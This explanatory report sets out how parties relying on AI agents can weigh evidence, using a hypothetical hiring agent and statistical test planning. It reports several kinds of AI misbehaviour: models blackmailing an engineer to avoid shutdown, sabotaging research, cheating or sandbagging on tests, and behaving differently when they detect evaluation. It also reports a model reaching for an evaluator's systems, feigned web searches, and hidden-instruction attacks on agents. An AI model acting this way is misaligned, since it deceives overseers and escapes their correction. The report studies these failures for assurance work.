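# What evidence different parties need before relying on an AI agent

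## Who relies on an AI agent, and what can count as evidence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with limited human input. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as a search engine, an email account or a calendar. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers and recruit staff. People come to rely on these agents, which means they let an agent's output or actions stand without fully checking them. The company that builds an agent, the organization that deploys it, the person who gives it tasks, the regulator who permits it and the people its actions affect all have reason to ask whether that reliance is sound. Each faces a different decision, has different things to lose and sees a different part of what the agent does, so a test result that is enough for one may be of no use to another.

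Definitions of an agent vary by field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products, all of which met four criteria. Each product had to make consequential decisions without continuous instruction, pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into steps (in practice, by making at least three tool calls on its own), be able to change things in its surroundings as well as converse, and handle instructions that leave much unspecified. The ability to change things matters most for questions of evidence.

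### Errors that become actions

A language model can explain an investment strategy, while an agent can place the trades. This example comes from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools. The study also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it does unasked. An agent's tools determine which actions are possible, and its configuration determines how many of them it takes without approval. Two employers using the same recruiting agent can therefore face different risks if only one requires a person's approval before the agent rejects a candidate.

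A chatbot's mistake usually causes harm only if somebody acts on it. Staufer and colleagues point out that agents can cause harm directly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, notes that people may therefore have no chance to intervene first.

An agent's mistakes can also harm people who never used it. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot asked the question, but an applicant whose file is discarded by a recruiter's agent took no part in the exchange. The applicant may not know that an agent was involved, because most of the 30 products in the index do not, by default, disclose to end users or third parties that they are AI.

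### A hiring agent and its five parties

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that finds, screens and contacts job applicants and schedules their interviews. An employer buys it, a recruiter on the employer's staff works with it, an employment regulator has authority over its use, and an applicant gets an interview or a rejection. The case is invented, but it resembles a real product. The AI Agent Index's *LinkedIn Talent Agents* entry describes a product, available since October 2024, for creating job postings and candidate searches, drafting messages and scheduling interviews.

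| Party | Decision | Gains and losses | What it can observe for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (the vendor) | Whether to release the agent, and for which uses | Sales; lawsuits and lost customers | The agent's design and its own test results, but little of what becomes of applicants |
| Deployer (the employer) | Whether to put the agent to work under its own authority, and with what permissions | Cheaper and faster hiring; missed candidates and legal liability | Its own applicants, hires and complaints, but not the vendor's unpublished tests |
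| User (the recruiter) | Whether to accept this shortlist or send this message | Time; blame for a poor shortlist | The output on the screen and any file the recruiter opens |
| Regulator | Whether to allow such agents, on what conditions, and when to intervene | Protection for applicants at many employers; discrimination it missed, or a useful product it blocked | Complaints, and whatever the law lets it demand |
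| Affected person (the applicant) | Whether to apply, ask for human review or contest a rejection | A job, or the loss of one | One application and its outcome |

An AI agent's user is not always human. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) counts anyone or anything that issues the initial request as a user, so a general chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent becomes that agent's user. In the hiring case, the user is a person with limited time for checking.

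The same tool can affect these parties very unequally. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, describes a complaint by an applicant who says Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. No court has tested the allegation yet. If it is true, he lost his chance at all of those jobs, while each employer missed one candidate.

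Applicants can also observe less than it seems. *Humanless Resources?* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group posted ten identical job listings and submitted an invented candidate to each, using the same CV every time. Both platforms gave identical submissions different scores, and on Talenteria the gap was wide enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. A real applicant would apply once and see one result, so they could not have detected the problem. Recruiters were hardly better placed, since the platforms offered little or no explanation of how they turned a CV into a score.

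### Claims, evidence and assurance

A claim is a specific statement about an agent that evidence can support or refute. An example is "When it screens English-language applications for warehouse jobs, the agent discards no more than 2 in 100 applicants who meet the posted requirements." This claim can be tested because it is clear what would make it false, whereas "The agent is fair" is too vague to test. For evidence, experienced recruiters might re-read a sample of kept and discarded applications without knowing what the agent decided. The sample size needed depends on the decision at stake.

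Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, require a defined test condition, a success criterion and a documented boundary beyond which the property fails before a capability is treated as demonstrated. The warehouse claim has the first two but would still need the third. For instance, it might not hold for applicants who gained their experience in another country under unfamiliar job titles.

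Someone also has to choose which claim to test. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, separates checking whether a system performs as its maker says from examining it against criteria that do not come from the maker. Checking the maker's claims is suited to yes-or-no findings, and American consumer law already provides remedies against false claims. The weakness is that the seller chooses what gets checked. According to LinkedIn's own figures, reported by the trade publication HR Brew (2025), early customers of its hiring agent saved more than four hours per role and reviewed 62% fewer profiles. These figures may all be accurate, but they don't show whether the agent passed over the right people. Reviewing fewer profiles saves recruiters time, but it also means that no human looked at the candidates whose profiles went unread.

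Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, held by someone who did not gather the evidence. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) set out the idea in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). People can trust a system that does not deserve it or distrust one that does, and both mistakes do harm. Avoiding them requires finding out whether the system is trustworthy and communicating the finding, at the right level of detail, to those who must act on it. CDEI borrowed its model from accounting, where an assurance engagement has a responsible party, a practitioner who examines the subject matter against suitable criteria, and a user of the resulting conclusion. With the hiring agent, these would typically be the vendor, a testing firm and the employer, and the applicant would have no role unless someone added one.

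Four related terms are easy to confuse. An *evaluation* measures or examines something about an agent, and anyone can carry one out, including the vendor. An *audit* examines claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. Companies also run internal audits, but in this report "audit" alone means one done by an independent outsider. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement that something meets a published standard. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure a supplier uses to show that a product meets legal or technical requirements, usually before sale, and it can include testing, inspection and certification. A vendor could therefore evaluate its hiring agent thoroughly without holding a certificate. It could also hold a certificate for its management procedures even though no outsider has measured how the agent treats applicants.

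### Kinds of evidence

**Benchmark scores** come from a fixed set of tasks that every system attempts under the same rules, which makes products easy to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that scores bunch near the top until they no longer separate one model from another, that test conditions differ from real use, and that models increasingly recognize a test and behave differently in it. Many benchmarks also don't measure consistency. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, note that SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, measures whether an agent resolves an issue once, not whether three runs would produce the same repair. Privacy International tested this kind of consistency with its ten identical CVs.

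In **adversarial tests**, or red-teaming, people or programs try to make the agent fail. For example, a tester might give it a CV containing an instruction, hidden from human readers, to recommend the candidate. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed one proves much less, because red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources.

**Trials in the real workflow** provide more relevant evidence for deciding whether to rely on an agent. An employer could run the agent alongside its recruiters for two months, block it from sending anything, and compare its shortlists with theirs. The result holds for that employer's jobs and applicants but may not carry over to a hospital or a law firm.

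Once the agent is in service, **operating logs** record what it did, including the searches it ran, the files it discarded and the messages it sent. Ozturk and Aydiner warn that a record can be complete, signed and independently verifiable while the answer it describes is wrong. For example, a log can show that the agent discarded an application on Tuesday morning, but someone has to read the application to find out whether the agent should have discarded it.

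**Incident records** collect cases in which a system caused harm, including failures that no tester thought to look for. Incidents involving misuse and user safety are increasing as agents spread, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But a record exists only if someone noticed and reported the harm, and a rejected job applicant often cannot tell whether a hiring agent harmed them. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that the agent treats people well.

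**Documents about process** describe how the developer built and tested the agent, what data it used and who approved the release. They are evidence of whether anyone looked for a problem, but only indirect evidence of whether the problem exists. They are often missing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries across the 30 agents.

**Outsiders' opinions** include audit reports, certificates and the judgments of researchers or journalists. Their value depends on how much the outsider could see and who paid for the work. CDEI cited two failures from older industries. Volkswagen programmed cars to show false emissions figures during testing, and before the 2008 financial crisis rating agencies gave their highest grade to mortgage securities that turned out to be nearly worthless.

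Which of these matters most depends on how a party relies on the agent. Pranav V and colleagues consider the same software patch handled in different ways. If a programmer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent installs it unreviewed, the main questions are how severe an unnoticed failure would be and how consistent the agent is, since it will also make the next decision unsupervised. Similarly, a recruiter who reads each draft rejection letter needs to see the grounds for the rejection, whereas an employer that lets the agent send the letters needs logs, repeated trials and a way to reverse a wrong rejection.

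### Published lists of what each party needs

Several groups have tried to set out what each party needs. CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) identifies six roles: policymakers, regulators, executives who buy or deploy AI, developers, frontline users and affected individuals. Their interests can conflict. Developers and executives may both want fair outcomes, but each would like the other to be accountable, with developers saying they only supply a tool and executives saying they only use one. Later that year, CDEI's roadmap added a conflict closer to the applicant's position, which is that companies may offer people explanations that are reassuring but meaningless.

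*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE that grades an autonomous system's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The first requirement for bystanders is that the system identify itself as autonomous at the start of any interaction. Most of the agents in the 2025 index would not meet this requirement by default.

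The lists from 2026 focus more on particular decisions. In Ozturk and Aydiner's table, deployers ask whether they can defend a decision afterwards, and auditors and regulators ask whether they can reconstruct what the system did without privileged access from the vendor. Analysts ask whether to rely on a statement, challenge it or escalate it. Individual users want to check the basis of an answer themselves and get the same result twice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) covers legal AI, where courts decide which tools to approve and which filings to accept. People who represent themselves carry some of a lawyer's duties without the training. Legal AI vendors ask whether it is ethical *not* to use their tools, and other parties warn courts against accepting vendors' claims without evidence.

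| List | Developer | Deployer | User | Regulator | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDEI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winfield and colleagues | No | No | Yes | As certifiers | As public and bystanders |
| *From Process to Evidence* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Courts, in part | Only litigants who use the tools |
| Ozturk and Aydiner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pranav V and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

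(Pranav V and colleagues do speak of "developers", but they mean programmers who work with an agent, who are its users in the terms above.)

None of the lists treats trustworthiness as something a single score could report to everybody. In every list that includes both users and overseers, users need help with the output in front of them, while overseers need to reconstruct events later.

The scope of each paper explains the gap in the last column. Ozturk and Aydiner consider individuals who have an answer and can ask for it again, which a rejected applicant cannot do. Pranav V and colleagues leave out bias and societal concerns because they consider these part of an agent's general conduct, not of a specific act of reliance. That is defensible for a software patch, but in hiring it leaves out the applicant's main question, because the employer relies on the agent while the applicant bears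 the consequences of its errors.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) partly corrects this by saying that an audit should include the perspectives of people who experience the consequences of a system's decisions or failures, since the same failure can affect different people differently. Consulting applicants does not by itself give them evidence they can use. In its roadmap, CDEI said that affected individuals need to understand enough about the use of AI in decisions about them to exercise their rights, but it listed their own role in demonstrating trustworthiness as "N/A". Privacy International's test suggests that more can be learned from the applicant's side than that entry implies, though the test required an organization that could post the jobs as well as apply for them.

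## How to set the amount of evidence a decision needs

The published lists of evidence each party needs give the kinds but not the amounts. El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the EU's AI Act and the US government's risk management framework both call for evaluation without defining how much is enough.

A party can use five steps to work out how much evidence its decision needs. It names the decision, writes down the claim that the decision depends on, estimates the harm from wrongly relying on the agent and from wrongly rejecting it, works out the success rate that would make reliance worthwhile, and calculates how many trials it would take to show that the agent reaches that rate.

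### From a decision to a required success rate

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) describe a decision by its possible actions, the possible states of the world, the value of each action in each state, and how likely each state seemed beforehand. They measure the value of information by how much it could improve the decision. By this measure, a test is worthless if the employer would do the same thing whatever the result.

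In the hiring case, the employer might choose between letting the agent screen applications alone and having a recruiter read each one. The claim is then that the agent handles at least a certain share of applications correctly, as judged by experienced recruiters.

The employer can make two mistakes. It can rely on the agent when the agent is wrong, which costs a loss L, or decline to rely on it when the agent would have been right, which forgoes a benefit B. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average result of relying on it is pB − (1 − p)L. Reliance pays when this is above zero, and rearranging gives the break-even rule:

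p > L / (B + L)

Suppose a recruiter is deciding whether to send the agent's draft messages unchecked. A good draft saves 5 minutes and a bad one takes 15 minutes to fix, so the agent has to succeed more than 15/20, or 75%, of the time. When the agent screens applications, the employer saves $20 of staff time on each correct decision but loses an average of $5,000 in missed hires and legal claims on each wrong one, so the agent has to be right more than 5,000/5,020, or 99.6%, of the time. The sample claim about warehouse jobs in the previous section allowed 2 errors in 100 qualified applicants. An error rate of 2% would lose the employer about $80 per application.

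The rule comes from medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Doctors often set this threshold by intuition, and their thresholds vary widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

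Medicine defines the benefit of treatment as the difference between treating a sick patient and leaving that patient untreated. Likewise, B and L should compare the agent with whatever would happen without it. If a recruiter would have discarded the same applicant, the agent's error costs the employer nothing extra. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same probability twice, so L should be the cost of one error, not the average cost of errors across all applications. They also let decision-makers weight harms by their own values. An employer that gives a dollar of legal loss three times the weight of a dollar of wages would set L at $15,000 and require 99.87%.

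Reducing the average loss, L, may be easier than proving a higher success rate. If the employer holds every rejection for two days so that a recruiter can reverse it, and this cuts L to $200, the required success rate falls to 91%.

An agent that misses the required rate overall may still meet it on part of the work. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents a method that uses experts' assessments of answers from a pilot to choose which answers to release without human review. The organization sets a maximum error rate for the released answers. The relevant assessments are therefore those of the pilot answers the method would release, since the pilot's overall error rate could be quite different.

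### Why no success rate is enough for the applicant

An applicant whom a human recruiter would have interviewed gains nothing if the agent also selects them, so B is zero. If the agent rejects them, they lose a chance at the job. The success rate the agent must exceed, L / (B + L), is therefore 1 whatever the size of the loss, and no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time. A more accurate agent makes the loss rarer, but the savings still go to the employer.

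Some applicants gain from the agent, such as those a hurried recruiter would have overlooked. If the agent overlooks fewer qualified people than recruiters do, applicants as a group benefit. But the employer decides whether to rely on the agent, so an individual applicant can do little with even good evidence about its error rate.

The applicant decides whether to apply, ask for human review or contest a rejection. If they are told that an agent was involved, they know there may be something to contest, and reasons help them judge whether the rejection was a mistake. A remedy, such as a fresh review by a person, can undo the mistake, which directly reduces L.

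A regulator setting a standard for employers can also count the applicant's loss. If a wrongful rejection costs an applicant $20,000 in wages, adding this to the employer's $5,000 loss raises the required success rate to 99.92%.

### From a success rate to a number of trials

If the agent's true failure rate is q, the chance that it completes n test applications without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n.

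Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that an agent with a higher failure rate would pass all n trials less than one time in 20.

The recruiter can tolerate a failure rate of 25% and so needs about 12 clean trials. The employer can tolerate about 0.4% and needs about 750. Combining the two rules gives the number of clean trials directly, as about 3 × (1 + L/B).

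For a severe harm, such as sending one applicant's medical details to another, a regulator might set a limit of one in 100,000 directly instead of deriving it from prices. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, showing that an agent meets this limit takes 299,572 trials without a failure, compared with 299 for a limit of one in 100. If an expert spends five minutes checking each trial, the larger test takes about 25,000 hours to check.

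| Party | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Required success rate | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 75% | About 12 |
| Employer | $20 | $5,000 | 99.6% | About 750 |
| Regulator, for a severe harm | Not priced | Not priced | 99.999% | About 300,000 |
| Applicant | Possibly nothing | A chance at a job | No rate is enough | No number is enough |

These figures are minimums because they assume the test has no failures. With one failure the employer needs about 1,200 trials, and with two about 1,600. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control policies, shows that the required number of trials grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

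Requiring zero failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with half the failure rate the employer can tolerate would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 750 trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans for this kind of system by limiting both the chance of passing a bad one and the chance of failing a good one. To give the agent in this example an 80% chance of passing, the employer would need about 4,900 trials and could allow up to 12 failures.

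A smaller test may not be enough to tell whether an agent meets a requirement. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for retesting agents after changes, therefore allows a verdict of "inconclusive". In its example, the agent needed a success rate of 85%, but 50 trials could establish only that its rate was at least 78.9%.

The tester should also fix the number of trials in advance. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the employer's limit has a 5% chance of completing 750 trials without a failure. If the vendor repeats the whole test ten times and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting no failures rises to 40%.

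In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a bound on the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound stays valid no matter when the tester stops. Using records of real coding sessions, they needed about 3,000 labelled sessions on average to show that this chance was below 10%. When an AI model did most of the labelling and they collected accurate labels only for a sample, they needed about 900 accurate labels but almost 9,000 sessions.

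The 95% level is a convention, and some decisions need stronger evidence. Kaur derives the strength needed from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be and how likely the system seemed to be unsafe before testing. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the system is safe, needs evidence that shifts those odds by a factor of 100. A regulator who starts out more suspicious needs stronger evidence. For the factor of 100, if "unsafe" means a failure rate of one in 100 and "safe" means half that, 915 trials without a failure are enough. If the unsafe rate is one in 10,000 and the safe rate is again half that, the regulator needs 92,097.

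### Smaller groups need their own trials

Suppose that 4% of applicants earned their qualifications abroad. A random sample of 750 applications contains about 30 of theirs. If the agent handles all 750 correctly, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 0.4% overall, but about 10% for this group. An agent that mishandled 10% of this group's applications and made no other errors would have an overall failure rate of 0.4%, so an employer looking only at the overall rate could accept it.

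Drug safety researchers face the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they can apply the rule of three separately to age and gender groups when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect.

To get the 0.4% bound for applicants with foreign qualifications, the employer needs 750 clean trials from that group alone. It would have to sample about 18,750 applications at random to find that many. Selecting extra applications from the group takes far fewer trials, although the tester then has to reweight the results to calculate an overall rate.

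### Trials that repeat one another

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test cases often resemble one another and fail together. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the example of several texts by the same person, because a model may interpret one person's writing better than another's.

The usual correction divides the number of trials by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster. ρ measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a vendor produces 750 test applications by writing 75 CVs in ten versions each. If ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 750 applications carry as much information as about 395 independent ones.

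The correction can be far larger. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of AI models on industrial maintenance, many questions came from the same rules, so the design effect was about 40. This reduced the effective sample to around 130 questions and widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. With a design effect that large, the employer's 750 trials would provide only as much information as about 19 independent trials.

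Repeating one case adds even less evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Running one CV ten times can reveal inconsistency, which matters when an organization decides whether to deploy an agent, but it still tests the agent on only one applicant.

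Standard error bars can be inaccurate when test questions are clustered. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating confidence intervals for such questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters was accurate across sample sizes.

Readers of a test report also need to know what counted as one trial. Kaur examines Anthropic's report that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the published figures do not show how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because each user receives a response.

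### Test tasks unlike the real work

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for tasks like those in the test. If an agent fails mainly on career changers and the vendor's test includes almost none, the agent can pass thousands of trials and still fail often at an employer that attracts them. Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no bound on the failure rate in use without some assumption linking the test tasks to the tasks in use.

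Using real tasks helps but doesn't remove the problem. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next response. For most types of misbehaviour, their predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2. Since the conversations were real, the main cause appears to have been differences between the test environment and the live product.

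Models can also recognize artificial tests. In the same study, a detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs and about 5% of real conversations as evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, more trials of the same kind will only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

Even when the tasks are realistic, reviewers can miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports "zero events", readers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If reviewers catch only half of a hiring agent's errors, 750 trials with no reported errors support an upper limit of about 0.8% on its failure rate, twice what the employer can tolerate.

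### Updates and attackers

Test results describe the version the tester ran. A vendor may later change the underlying model, the instructions or the tools. El Filali and Bedar note that even a change in the spacing of text can shift a model's measured performance considerably. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during the life of one model release than from one release to the next, partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions. An employer that ran 750 trials in March may therefore know little about the agent it is using in June, even if the product has the same name.

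Attackers create a different problem, because they choose their cases. Suppose the agent approves any CV containing a certain hidden phrase, and the phrase occurs by chance in one CV in a million. Random testing will almost certainly miss this flaw, but once an applicant finds the phrase and posts it online, it may appear in hundreds of CVs a week.

Attack tests go out of date for the same reason. Government testers at CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. But new attacks they developed for the upgraded model succeeded far more often than the known ones.

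The setting in which an agent works matters as well. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026 and since overtaken by newer ones. In a restricted coding environment, hidden-instruction attacks failed in all 200 attempts, which by the rule of three would suggest a success rate below 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th.

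Skilled attackers can make testing more efficient if the tester knows how good they are. Kaur considers a hypothetical attack campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that don't trigger a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. A campaign that breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often would provide no evidence. To learn which kind of campaign they have, testers need to try it on a system known to have the weakness. They must also count the whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt within it builds on the last.

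### Losses that nobody can price

Some losses are hard to quantify. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of the psychological and social harm of preventive breast removal for a woman with a high genetic risk of cancer. In hiring, the humiliation of a discriminatory rejection and the damage to an employer's reputation are also hard to quantify.

The employer can still use a range if it can't name the exact cost of a wrong decision. If it thinks the cost is between $500 and $50,000, it needs between 78 and about 7,500 clean trials. It can also start from the number of trials it can run. With 300 clean trials, relying on the agent is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than about $1,980. The employer may find it easier to say whether the true cost is above or below that figure than to name an exact one.

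This approach stops working when a very rare failure could do enormous harm. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Li and colleagues add that if the possible harm has no upper limit, sampling cannot put a limit on the expected harm, because an event too unlikely to show up in any test could still account for most of it. For such harms, it makes more sense to restrict what the agent can do. An employer worried about leaked medical records can deny the agent access to them and check that restriction without running 300,000 trials.

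## Evidence a developer needs before releasing an agent

Until the hiring agent is released, its vendor can change anything about it, for example by removing a dangerous permission. Throughout development the vendor decides what to fix, and at the end it decides whether to release the agent and for which uses. An error rate with a margin of error may be enough for much of the release decision, but to fix anything the vendor has to know why the agent fails.

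El Filali and Bedar explain that a test score's level matters less to a developer than whether the score has dropped since the last change. They consider error analysis the most important part of evaluation. This involves reading the records of what the agent did, step by step, and sorting the failures by type. Some failures are caused by faults in the test, such as instructions that omit a file location the grading program expects.

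Suppose a test marks 40 of the hiring agent's rejections as wrong. In 25 of them, the file reader cut off the CV after two pages. Another ten involved career changers, and in the last five the experts who wrote the answer key made a mistake. The vendor needs to repair the file reader, change the agent's training or instructions, and correct the key. A recruiter could do little with this breakdown, and an applicant even less, because neither can change the software.

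### Fixing the fault or fixing the score

A fix can raise a test score while leaving most of the problem in place. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes took drastic action in invented scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The researchers considered whether the safety training had accidentally encouraged this behaviour, whether other training had caused it, or whether the safety training had a gap. They concluded that a gap was the main cause. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat without tools, while the scenarios gave the model tools and left it to act.

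The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. Before this training, it misbehaved in 22% of test runs, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also reasoned about the ethics of the choice, and to about 1% with almost three times as much training text.

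Training on test-like cases brought no such improvement on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice worked better. It improved the model's results on the original test by as much, using one twenty-eighth of the text, and produced the best overall result on the audits.

Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The experiments used small and mid-sized models from one company, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Any developer can still follow their suggestion to keep some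 tests out of training and check each repair against them. If the hiring vendor writes 5,000 practice CVs for career changers, it should test the agent on real career changers' applications that were kept out of training.

### From a list of harms to a set of tests

Before deciding on release, the vendor needs a list of the ways the agent could cause harm. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety engineers identify hazards, assess and control the risk from each, and set an acceptable level of risk. The hiring agent might discard qualified people, treat some groups worse than others, obey instructions hidden in a CV, send one applicant's details to another, or offer interviews that nobody authorized. The vendor can find more hazards by asking, for each of the agent's tools, what would happen if the agent used it wrongly.

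For each hazard, the developer can test capability and propensity. A capability test shows whether the agent can do the harmful thing. Testers might tell it to find medical details in an email archive and give it as much help as they can. If it still fails, the hazard is probably small. If it succeeds, testers can measure propensity by giving the agent ordinary work in which it could do the same thing unprompted, and counting how often it does.

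Models can distort both kinds of test. A model may deliberately underperform on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, which made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert. A tester who recorded only whether the model solved the task would have missed the most important result.

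### When the agent recognizes the test

The previous section described a detector that could tell most conventional tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the same ability in 12 models, using 746 records of tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest 89%. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat these results as an upper limit on how well models would detect tests unprompted. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and prompts from real use in all six models it examined.

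A model's ability to recognize a test matters mainly if it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and true and false descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

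*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with a more familiar result, less cheating when a model is told that it is being tested. When one added sentence said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added sentence also hinted at what the test was for.

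The vendor therefore can't correct for test recognition by adding a fixed margin to its error rate, since it doesn't know whether the measured rate is too high or too low. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer intends, because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

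Replaying real work avoids many of the clues that a model could use to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model to predict how often it would misbehave. For types of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by at least half, they correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming no change gave a closer estimate for 9 of the 20 types of misbehaviour. Replay is most useful when a new version behaves differently, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. The hiring vendor could replay last quarter's applications, if its customers and the law allow it.

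### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard is anything that prevents an agent's error from doing harm. The hiring agent might have a filter for hidden instructions, a second model that watches the first, and the two-day hold on rejections. The vendor can test each of these by feeding it known errors and counting how many get through. AISI tested its cheating monitor this way, using examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

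The planted errors should come from the agent's real mistakes. If the vendor invents obvious ones, such as rejecting a forklift driver with 20 years' experience, recruiters will catch nearly all of them and the hold will seem more effective than it is. The vendor also needs to test the safeguards together. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of errors will together let through 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same errors.

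### Assembling the argument for release

A *safety case* is an organized argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Feakins and colleagues trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. Claims state what has to be true, and evidence establishes facts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects the facts to the claim. Safety engineers also look for *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

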